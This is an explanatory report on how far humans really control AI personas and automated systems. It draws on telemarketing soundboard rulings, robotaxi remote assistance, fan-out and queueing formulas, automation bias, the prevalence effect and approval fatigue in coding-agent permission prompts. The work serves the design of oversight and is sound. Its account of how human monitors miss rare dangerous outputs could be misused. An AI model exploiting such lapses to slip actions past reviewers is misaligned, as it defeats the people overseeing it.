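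FTC staff decided against keeping the exemption for agents who handled one call at a time, partly because the rule covers "any outbound telephone call that delivers a prerecorded message". A clip is a prerecorded message however many calls the agent is handling. The staff also thought that some calls were no better than robocalls, even with an agent assigned to each one. In their example, reported by the National Law Review, the agent plays a sales offer and transfers the customer to the seller once the customer says "yes" or presses 1. An agent on such a call may listen to all of it without making any decision that a machine couldn't.

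Staff's argument from the rule's wording is stronger than they needed. The wording was the same in 2009, so if it settles the question, their first letter was wrong from the start and the later abuses are irrelevant. The abuses matter if one interprets the ban according to its purpose, as staff did in 2009, but then a limit of one call per agent, with an exception for calls that only play an offer, might have been enough.

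Arnold & Porter's *FTC Reverses Course on Soundboard Technology to Curtail Abusive Telemarketing Calls* (2016) notes that, even after the reversal, the rule did not cover soundboard use in political calls, purely informational calls, calls from charities themselves or calls that customers had made. Professional fundraisers could still use soundboard without written consent to reach a charity's members and previous donors, but not to find new ones.

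### What the courts decided, and what they didn't

The Soundboard Association, which represents companies that make or use the technology, sued in January 2017. It argued that the FTC should have consulted the public before changing its position. It also argued that the rule restricted speech based on its content, because it treated appeals to new donors differently from appeals to previous donors.

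In *Soundboard Association v. United States Federal Trade Commission* (2017), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. He held that staff did not have to consult anyone because they had interpreted an existing rule, not made a new one. He also held that the different treatment of donors depended on their relationship with the charity, not on what the caller said. He did not consider whether the staff's interpretation was right, because the association had not asked him to strike it down as unreasonable.

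A year later the appeals court voted two to one to dismiss the case on a different ground. Courts can review only an agency's final decisions, and this letter was a staff opinion that the FTC's commissioners had never adopted. The court also cancelled Judge Mehta's decision.

| Question | District court, 2017 | Appeals court, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a court review the letter? | Yes | No |
| Did the FTC have to consult the public first? | No | No ruling |
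| Does the rule violate free speech? | No | No ruling |
| Is a soundboard call a "prerecorded message" under the rule? | No ruling | No ruling |

Headlines such as Kelley Drye's *Judge Upholds FTC Staff Opinion that Avatar Calls are Prerecorded Messages* are therefore easy to misread. ("Avatar" is another name for soundboard.) The judge upheld the way staff had issued their opinion. After the appeal, the FTC (2018) told marketers that its message "has not changed". That was true, but the appeals court had not endorsed the message either. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019.

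The appeals judges noted that Call Assistant had not mentioned simultaneous calls when it asked for the opinion. In their view, the 2009 letter therefore never approved such calls, and companies could not reasonably have relied on it for that purpose. They added that staff might not have taken seven years to reconsider if the industry had corrected the omission. Judge Patricia Millett dissented because she thought the majority was ignoring that the 2016 letter, in practice, made companies choose between closing and risking large penalties.

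### The industry's reply

Soundboard companies objected that the FTC was punishing responsible users along with the abusers. The Professional Association for Customer Engagement (2019), a trade association for call centres, told the Supreme Court that FTC staff had confused proper users with "rogue outliers" and that the problem needed a narrower remedy. One developer reported investing more than $10 million in soundboard since 2009. A company that used it for about 90 per cent of its charity fundraising calls expected to lay off about 200 people, many of whom had accents or speech impediments that would keep them from working as ordinary agents. Penalties could reach about $40,000 per call.

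The Soundboard Association's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018) argued that the FTC could have punished the abuses under its existing rules. For example, a telemarketer who left a customer waiting too long might break the rule against abandoning calls, and soundboard systems could measure the delay in fractions of a second.

The objection has some force, because an agent who handled one call at a time and spoke whenever a clip didn't fit was doing what staff had approved. It's hard to know how many agents worked this way. Staff wrote that "some companies" ran simultaneous calls, so most companies may not have. But the trade group representative said that no call centre would pay for soundboard if each agent could handle only one call at a time, which implies that simultaneous calls were normal in the business. If that was right, even a narrower rule against simultaneous calls would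 have ended the industry, at least for sales calls.

### Workers who only clicked

A similar dispute concerned machines that dial numbers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system". Another agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had held since 2003 that the basic function of such a system was to dial "without human intervention", so call centres added a human to the dialling process.

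In one common arrangement, software showed a phone number to a worker called a clicker agent, who clicked to launch the call. If somebody answered, the system passed the call to a colleague, and the clicker moved to the next number without speaking to anyone. Clickers could see how many colleagues were free and wait to place calls when none were. In *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016), a federal court in Florida accepted that a debt collector's system of this kind was not an autodialler, because a human had to launch every call.

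The clicker did control whether a phone rang at that moment, but she had no say in what the person who answered would hear. Her click was legally relevant because the law concerned dialling, but it would be almost no evidence that she controlled the conversation.

Judges struggled to say how much human involvement was enough. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), an appeals court set aside the FCC's account of which equipment the Telephone Consumer Protection Act covered. One of the court's objections was that the FCC had called dialling without human intervention a basic function of an autodialler, but had refused to confirm that a machine unable to do this was exempt.

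The Supreme Court avoided the question in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). It held that an autodialler must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers, which excluded most systems that dial from a customer list, whether or not they used a clicker. The justices observed that every machine needs some human intervention, and declined to decide "how much automation is too much". If a rule about live AI personas required only human involvement, its enforcers would have to decide how much involvement is enough.

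### Recorded and artificial voices

The 1991 Act also restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and NorthStar Alarm Services and Yodel Technologies asked the FCC to exclude soundboard calls. As the National Law Review reports, Yodel argued that the restriction applied only to calls recorded from start to finish, and that a call was live if an operator remained available to interact. The National Consumer Law Center replied in its *Yodel Petition Comments* that it made no difference whether a customer heard one long recording or several short ones.

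In December 2020 an FCC bureau rejected both petitions. According to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021), the bureau held that a call uses a prerecorded voice even if a human must select the clips. The ruling discussed calls to homes, but Mintz notes that the Act has the same wording for mobile phones. Unlike the courts in the Soundboard Association's case, the bureau ruled on the substance, though under a different law.

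The FCC ruled in February 2024 that calls with AI-generated voices fall under the same restrictions, according to Public Citizen's *FCC Bans AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Under TCPA*. Despite that title, such calls remain legal if the customer has given the consent the Act requires. As with TikTok Shop's ban, the restrictions would probably still apply to an operator whose persona called customers in a synthetic voice, even if a handler approved each line. It is unclear how the restrictions apply to a performer who uses software to alter their voice.

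Both rulings were still in place in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts hearing civil claims under the Act must interpret it for themselves. The courts should give the FCC's reading appropriate respect but don't have to follow it, so a telemarketer could still persuade a judge that soundboard calls are live.

### Which conditions anyone could have checked

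The agent's ability to break in was the easiest of the 2009 letter's conditions to check from outside. A customer could ask for a live voice and see whether one came, and an FTC investigator who received a call could have done the same. Refusals were among the first signs of trouble in the complaints.

Customers could check only part of the claim that the agent determined the replies. They could tell when a reply didn't fit, but not whether the agent was busy with another call, the panel had no suitable clip, or software was choosing the clips.

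They could not check that an agent heard every word. The call centre's records could show that the sound reached a headset, but not that anybody was listening. A customer also could not tell whether the same agent stayed to the end, since the recorded voice would sound the same if the agent left or somebody else took over. The call centre's login records could have shown whether that happened.

The letter left out the most important condition, that an agent handle only one call at a time. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019) says Call Assistant had told staff that agents would work this way. The letter says only that a single agent always stays with a call. An agent with four calls open can stay with all four until they end, so a company could follow the letter's wording while violating the assumption behind it.

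Counting each agent's simultaneous calls would have exposed this within days. To do so, an investigator needs the start time, end time and agent's name for each call. Suppose one agent's calls run from 10:00 to 10:06, 10:02 to 10:05 and 10:04 to 10:09. All three are open between 10:04 and 10:05, so the agent's peak is three simultaneous calls.

An average can hide the overlap. Those calls add up to 14 minutes, and if the agent takes no others in that hour, she has an average of 0.23 calls open. An average above one proves that calls overlapped, but a lower figure doesn't prove that they didn't, so the investigator should ask for the peak. (How many conversations a person can safely handle is a separate question, which depends on the work.)

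Call centres could have supplied these figures. The Soundboard Association itself told the Supreme Court that any violation during a soundboard call was "trackable, measurable and reportable". If the exemption had required call centres to report the peak regularly, staff would not have had to wait for customers to notice a problem and complain.

Even if an agent never had more than one call open at a time, that would not have proved the agent was in control. The agent might play an offer and transfer everyone who said "yes." To detect this, an investigator would have to take the customer's side of a call, ask a question that none of the clips answered, and listen to how the agent responded.

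## How many personas one person can control

The number of calls an agent has open doesn't show how many she can handle. An operator has to work out that limit before a persona goes live, so that it can decide how many personas to give each handler and how long to delay what the personas say. The best evidence comes from people who control cars, drones and robots remotely.

### Driving and advising

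People who work remotely with cars either drive them or assist them. A remote driver watches the road on screens from a desk and steers, brakes and accelerates. *Remote Driving*, a guide from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes this as direct control of a vehicle from a distance. A remote assistant helps a car that drives itself. When the car's software can't resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request for help, and the assistant confirms that the car can proceed or suggests a path. The software then determines whether to follow the advice.

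Only the remote driver is in continuous control. Like the motion-capture performer behind Lili, she has to initiate every action. The remote assistant is like the human on call.

The companies insist on this difference. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles how humans help the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, published *Advice, not control* (2026) the same day. Waymo's agents do not watch any car continuously. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a shared pool. May Mobility's assistants come closer to approving decisions, because they can accept a driving choice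 that the car proposes outside its usual limits, though the car can still delay or reject it.

Some companies reserve direct control for exceptional cases. According to Tesla's letter to the senator, its staff may take the controls only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent make a stopped car move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

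A robotaxi company calls its remote staff advisers because it wants to show that its cars drive themselves. An operator whose persona falls under Douyin's rule would want to show that a human controls the persona, and could be tempted to describe the same job as control. If a handler does for Lili what a Waymo agent does for a car, Waymo's own account is good evidence that the handler doesn't control Lili.

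Makers of humanoid robots have used remote humans more directly. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people elsewhere controlled much of what they did. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. A guest talking to Optimus was in much the same position as a viewer talking to Lili, because the robot's body did not reliably show who was choosing the words.

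### How many cars per assistant

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that humans were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban areas, Gizmodo reported. The company added that an assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

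These figures give a rough estimate of the workload. Fifteen cars that each need help 2 per cent of the time would keep an assistant busy for 30 per cent of her shift, and twenty cars at 4 per cent would keep her busy for 80 per cent. The true workload was probably lower. According to Vogt's fuller statement in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, the cars often asked for help before they were sure they needed it and resolved many requests before a human looked.

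Waymo has more cars per agent, roughly 43 as of 17 February 2026, when it had a fleet of about 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time. This isn't its staffing ratio, which Waymo kept confidential in its letter to the senator. Some of the cars are presumably parked or charging at any moment, and some of the 70 agents deal with collisions and towing.

The distance driven is more informative. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles. At Cruise's 2023 rate, each agent would get 68 to 85 requests an hour, more than one a minute. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that better software has reduced the number of requests per mile. Both would help to explain how so few people can handle the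 work, but outsiders can't check either claim. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) lists as its first finding that all seven companies refused to disclose how often humans intervene.

The same investigation describes what can go wrong in a session that lasts seconds. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office asks whether the assistant was looking at an outdated picture, but the answer isn't known. Anyone who joins briefly has to judge a situation she hasn't been watching. A handler who joins a support call in its ninth minute may not know that the caller mentioned her pregnancy in the second minute.

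### One driver, one car

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found no jurisdiction that required one remote operator for each automated vehicle. Germany has since adopted a stricter rule for remote driving in the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), an ordinance that applies from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. A person driving one vehicle remotely may not drive another at the same time, and the vehicle's keeper must make sure that they don't.

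The ordinance also limits delay. It adds the time a picture takes to reach the driver's screen to the time her command takes to reach the car, and allows 0.2 seconds in total. At 50 km/h a car travels 2.8 metres in that time without anyone controlling it. If the delay grows, the driver must slow down until the car again covers no more than 2.8 metres before it can respond:

permitted speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

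With a delay of 0.25 seconds, 50 km/h becomes 40. Whatever the delay, the car may not exceed 80 km/h.

The driver's station must also check continuously that she is in her seat and paying attention. If she leaves, the car must stop safely. If her attention lapses, as is common in people who only monitor, the station warns her first, and the car stops if she doesn't react. She must log in with a personal key, and she and her station must both be in Germany.

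These rules would apply quite well to a persona. An operator could allow each handler one live persona, set a maximum delay, and make the persona stop if the handler leaves. The last rule would prevent the case in which Lili streams overnight while a technician sleeps near a phone.

Even if each driver can control only one vehicle at a time, a fleet can have fewer drivers than vehicles. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* describes plans by a Berlin car-sharing service to deliver rental cars remotely, and a driver who has delivered one car can then deliver another. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled a trucking fleet in which 125 remote drivers did the work of 250 ordinary ones. The fleet needed fewer drivers when remote driving was available for more of the day. Similarly,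 a company with ten virtual hosts could employ four performers, as long as no more than four hosts were live at once.

The senator's office cites research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no study or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The companies reply that delay matters less for them because the car keeps driving itself safely while it waits. This is a good argument if the car can do that, but it would be a poor one for a persona that keeps talking while it waits.

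### The fan-out formula

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can run effectively at once "fan-out". An early account by Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, starts from how a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. Their simplest example is a robot that travels in whatever direction it is told until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The time before its performance falls below an acceptable level is the neglect time, NT. The time a person needs to put it right is the interaction time, IT. Fan-out, N, is then:

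N = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a persona can safely be left alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time, or NT) and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it runs alone, the handler can attend to four others, so her fan-out, the number of personas she can run, is five. If a performer has to supply every word, NT is close to zero and fan-out is one. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point about driving a robot directly, which takes nearly all of a person's attention.

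The fan-out formula gives a limit of 25 cars per assistant if each Cruise car needs a human 4 per cent of the time, and 50 if each needs one 2 per cent of the time. Cruise assigned 15 to 20 cars to each assistant, below both limits.

There are good reasons to stay below it, since the formula assumes that machines need help in turn and that the person notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting, WT:

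N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each persona in the example waits 15 seconds before the handler gets to it, the same time the handler spends on it, the handler can control 60 / 30 + 1 = 3 personas instead of five. With a 45-second wait, the handler can control only two.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on 12 people, most of them with flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Fixing a drone's problem took 81.5 seconds on average. Drones waited about 35 seconds when a participant was busy with another drone, and about 264 seconds when the participant hadn't noticed the problem. Adding these waits to the formula for the busier missions reduced predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software participants used.

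One version of the software closely resembles monitoring with a broadcast delay. It armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This version did best, but its predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent because participants missed problems elsewhere. Another version highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule, but participants became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. An operator who gives a handler a panel full of suggestions might therefore make her job harder.

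The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against applying them to other kinds of work. They also intended the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. Their most useful finding for a persona's operator, who can easily measure a queue and overlook other delays, is that unnoticed problems caused much more delay than queues did.

Speech causes a deeper problem for the formula. The user of Olsen and Goodrich's robot can see that it has stopped at the tree. But after telling a pregnant viewer that the cream is safe, Lili goes on to the next question sounding exactly as she did before, so her operator gets no similar sign that something may be wrong.

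Suppose the model makes a dangerous claim once in every ten hours of streaming, and the operator accepts a 1 per cent chance of such a claim between checks. The handler may leave Lili alone for about six minutes between checks. If each check takes 15 seconds, the formula gives a limit of 25 personas per handler. But the handler would hear each persona for only 15 seconds in every 375, or 4 per cent of the time, so 96 per cent of the dangerous claims would go out while the handler was listening to other personas.

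Fan-out works for faults that last until somebody fixes them, such as a wrong price on the screen or a caller stuck in a loop. It is of very little use for a false sentence that is over in five seconds. An operator who relies on it should first identify which kind of fault the handler is there to prevent.

### When personas have to queue

If the personas ask for help, as Waymo's cars do, an operator can use queueing theory to estimate how long they will wait. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) used it to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself.

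Take 24 support-line personas, each of which needs a handler once an hour for an average of two minutes. That is 48 minutes of work in every hour, so one handler is busy 80 per cent of the time. It sounds comfortable, as she has 12 minutes an hour to spare. The average wait, however, is:

wait = length of help × busy share / (1 − busy share) = 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8 minutes

Requests arrive at irregular intervals, and the handler can't save her idle minutes for later. When three personas send requests within a minute of each other, the third has to wait until she has dealt with the other two. The less idle time she has overall, the longer each backlog takes to clear.

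If ten handlers share the requests from 240 personas, each handler is as busy as before, but the average wait falls from eight minutes to about 25 seconds because the ten are rarely all busy for long. The table uses the same assumptions.

| Personas per handler | Share of time busy | Average wait, one handler alone | Average wait, ten handlers sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 min | 1 sec |
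| 21 | 70% | 4 min 40 sec | 9 sec |
| 24 | 80% | 8 min | 25 sec |
| 27 | 90% | 18 min | 1 min 20 sec |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. This evidence makes 21 personas a better limit than 24, even with a large pool. An operator with a single handler would want far fewer, because callers are unlikely to wait almost five minutes for a voice to come back.

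These figures assume that requests arrive at random from a large pool, and that many take a short time to handle and a few take a long time. If every request took exactly two minutes, the eight-minute wait would halve. If instead there were exactly 24 personas and each stopped working while it waited, the wait would fall to a little under four minutes, because a waiting persona can't make another request.

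The assumption of randomness can also fail in the other direction, when requests arrive together, and the results are much worse. If Lili's maker recalled a batch of cream at noon, all 24 personas would face questions about it within a minute. One handler spending two minutes on each would reach the last persona after 46 minutes. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) sets staffing for driverless taxis so that the chance of having too few operators is one in a thousand. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* describes an extreme case covering the whole United States, in which 19,072 remote drivers face 147,000 simultaneous requests.

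A shared pool has another drawback that the table leaves out. The handler who answers may never have heard this caller before, so she has to read back through the conversation before she can help. If that adds a minute to each two-minute spell, 24 personas per handler would need 72 minutes of each handler's attention every hour. The queue would keep growing, however many handlers shared it at that ratio. An operator should therefore time the whole spell, including the reading, not just the reply.

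### Twelve words in five seconds

Queues of requests matter when personas ask the handler for help, but if she has to catch a mistake herself, the important measure is how much the persona says before she can stop it.

At 150 words a minute, a persona speaks two and a half words a second. If the handler silences it five seconds after a bad sentence starts, which is reasonably quick, the viewer has already heard about 12 words. That is enough for a complete claim, such as "Yes, it's completely natural, so you can use it all through pregnancy."

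These 12 words correspond to the 2.8 metres that a German car may travel out of control, but their main cause is different. The operator spends nearly all of the five seconds hearing the sentence, realising that it is wrong and deciding to act, so a faster connection would barely help. Waymo's one-way delay from the Philippines is 250 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about three and a half metres and a persona says less than one word. The operator also can't copy the German remedy of slowing down, because with a ten-second reaction time the persona would have to speak at 75 words a minute to stay within the same 12 words.

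A broadcast delay helps. If the handler hears Lili five seconds before the audience does, each second of delay lets the handler block two and a half more words, and a handler who reacts within five seconds can remove the whole sentence. The stop button must erase the delayed speech, because if it only silences the model, the audience will still hear the last five seconds.

A five-second delay may not be enough, because some sentences only become wrong at the end. The first nine words of "You can use it every day, including on your baby's face" sound fine. If the handler has to hear the whole sentence and then needs five seconds to react, the delay must be about ten seconds.

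The operator can shorten this delay by giving the handler text. A model usually writes a sentence much faster than a voice can speak it, so she can see all 12 words before the first is spoken. Reading them takes about three seconds at 250 words a minute. With two more seconds to decide and press the button, a five-second delay is enough even when the mistake comes at the end of the sentence.

How much the delay matters depends on how people talk to the persona. Livestream viewers type their questions and expect to wait while the host answers other people's, so five or even ten seconds will hardly bother them.

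The same delay is much more disruptive on the telephone. If the persona speaks 20 times in a support call, a five-second delay adds 100 seconds of silence, and a ten-second delay adds 200. Callers ask whether anyone is there or start explaining the problem again, and the delayed answer then plays over them. Longer calls also mean that more calls are open at once, so the operator needs more handlers for the same number of customers.

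A telephone operator could delay only the risky sentences. The persona could confirm an order number immediately but hold back any sentence about a refund, a fee or someone's health, saying "let me check that" while the handler reads it. This spares the caller most of the silence, but it relies on software to recognise the risky sentences, and the handler would never see one that the software missed.

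A delay of any length doesn't help if the handler is attending to another persona. If she listens to four in turn, she will be listening to a different one when three-quarters of the mistakes occur. Transcripts let her cover more personas, but not many more. Two personas that talk without a break produce 300 words a minute, and she reads 250. On support calls, where each persona may speak for only half of the time, three would produce 225 words a minute and keep her reading 90 per cent of the time. Two would take 60 per cent of her time, leaving some to think and intervene. If an operator wants a human to see every word before the public hears it, one handler can realistically control about two personas, however good the software is.

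### Choosing a ratio

An operator whose rule requires a human driver needs one handler for each live persona, just as Germany requires one driver for each moving car. This is also the best choice where a single sentence could do serious harm, because the persona never waits for a handler and the handler has followed the whole conversation. It is expensive, but the operator can save money by owning many personas and running few at a time, as the trucking simulation suggests.

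A handler who approves each answer before it is sent can control slightly more personas. Suppose each persona produces an answer every 40 seconds and she needs eight seconds to read and judge it. The basic formula gives five personas, which would leave her no spare time. Allowing for an eight-second wait before she gets to each answer reduces that to three, which would keep her busy for 60 per cent of her shift. The argument for approval is that a persona whose answer is queued stays silent rather than making a mistake. But the silence puts pressure on her to hurry, so the operator should set the number of personas per handler for its busiest hour.

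When a handler monitors personas, a queue leads to mistakes. An operator that chooses monitoring should assign each handler no more than about two talkative personas and give her a transcript and a delay of at least five seconds. The delay suits livestreams, where the audience hardly notices it, much better than telephone calls. An operator that can't afford enough handlers for that ratio could limit its personas to subjects where a wrong answer does little harm, and stop claiming that the handler controls what they say.

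A shared on-call pool is by far the cheapest option and a sensible way for many businesses to run a support line. If the pool is large enough, a persona that can't find an order can hand the caller to a person within seconds. But the persona needs an equivalent of Aurora's safe manoeuvre, so that it stops making promises while it waits. Extra staff won't help with mistakes the software fails to detect, and the pool doesn't satisfy a rule that requires live control.

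Whichever ratio an operator chooses, it will sometimes have too few handlers, because staff are ill or a product recall brings in a hundred questions at once. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator in its letter that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are, and can bring in more people, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. An operator can similarly take personas off the air during a shortage. That loses sales, so it's worth deciding in advance who has the authority to do it.

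## How live control turns into rubber-stamping

A handler with a single persona, a good delay and a working stop button can still end up changing nothing, often without anyone intending it. Suppose Lili's handler must approve every drafted answer. In her first week, the handler reads them all carefully and rejects several a day. Then the vendor improves the model, and she finds less to reject. Her attention drifts, and because she never answers viewers herself, she forgets much of what she knew about the cream. Her manager notices that she rejects almost nothing and gives her a second persona, then a third. When Lili tells a pregnant viewer that the cream is safe, the operator finds the handler's approval in the log and blames the handler.

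Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, but seldom in live conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, for example, that most randomised studies of AI advice to doctors used written cases. Results from X-rays, cell images and computer commands can show whether a handler's performance will probably improve or worsen, but not how many of Lili's bad sentences the handler would miss.

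### Following a machine that is usually right

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A handler makes the first error if she approves a false answer about pregnancy, and the second if she never hears the answer because she is waiting for an alert that doesn't come.

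*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

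The ten correct suggestions may not have been necessary. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. People's reliance on it was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Those who learned after each conversation whether they had been right came to follow the always-right chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, at least as often as the always-right one.

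Lili's handler gets very little feedback of this kind. If a viewer develops a rash a week after the stream, the handler probably never hears about it.

Other studies have found much weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, while all four that didn't find it tested experts on work like their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice and changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of them, about 7 per cent. That figure looks small partly because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right.

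People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups made this mistake more often than they followed incorrect advice.

A handler's expertise therefore matters a lot. Someone hired to watch a shopping host usually isn't a dermatologist, so she is more like the online workers than the pathologists. The operator will notice if the handler rejects good answers, because Lili will keep falling silent, but nobody notices when the handler accepts bad ones.

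An operator can detect automation bias when the model's quality changes. Suppose Lili starts selling a new sunscreen that the model has little information about, and its drafts get worse. A handler who judges the drafts will reject more of them. If the handler's override rate doesn't rise, she is probably deferring to the model.

### When there is almost nothing to reject

Improving the model protects viewers, but it makes the handler's remaining work harder. If Lili gives an answer every 40 seconds, her handler reads 540 in a six-hour shift. If one answer in 500 contains a dangerous claim, the handler will see about one per shift.

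People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made it widely known in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They note that making targets rare can, by itself, raise the share people miss from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. They found that people could tell rare targets from harmless items about as well as common ones, but wanted more evidence before reporting them. Professional screeners and radiologists showed much the same pattern as novices. The average effect may be somewhat inflated, because smaller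 studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

So knowing the leaflet isn't enough for Lili's handler. In her first week, "gentle for mums-to-be" would have made her stop and check. After 5,000 harmless answers, she may read the same phrase, feel a slight doubt and let it through.

Adding approvers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10 per cent of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1 per cent of those cells. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further, because the vote is wrong whenever most of the students miss a cell.

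The voting rule makes a large difference. If three handlers each miss half of the bad answers independently, a majority vote also misses half, but a rule that lets any one of them block an answer misses only an eighth. Real handlers would miss more than an eighth under this second rule because they tend to miss the same things. It would also block more good answers than a majority vote.

The usual sign of the prevalence effect is that the handler overrides fewer drafts and accepts the rest faster. Both changes can also mean that the model has improved. To tell the difference, the operator can have someone else check a sample of accepted drafts without time pressure. Suppose the handler rejects one draft in 2,000, always correctly, and the checker finds errors in one accepted draft in 200. In every 2,000 drafts, the handler then stops one error and misses about ten, so she catches about one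 in eleven.

### Attention runs out

People also get worse at watching as time passes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s by having people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They began to miss more of the jumps within about half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in early vigilance experiments soon disappeared, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Monitoring a persona by ear is more like those experiments, because a false sentence is over in five seconds. Text awaiting approval stays on the screen, as an X-ray does, so a handler who monitors speech has less chance of recovering from a lapse in attention than one who approves text.

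Boredom may explain much of the prevalence effect as well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 per cent of the displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets. This doesn't fit easily with the view that people simply demand more evidence, and it would make breaks and variety more promising remedies.

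The evidence closest to a handler's work comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

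Most commands are harmless, so a 97 per cent acceptance rate doesn't prove anybody was careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

To see what users would catch, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

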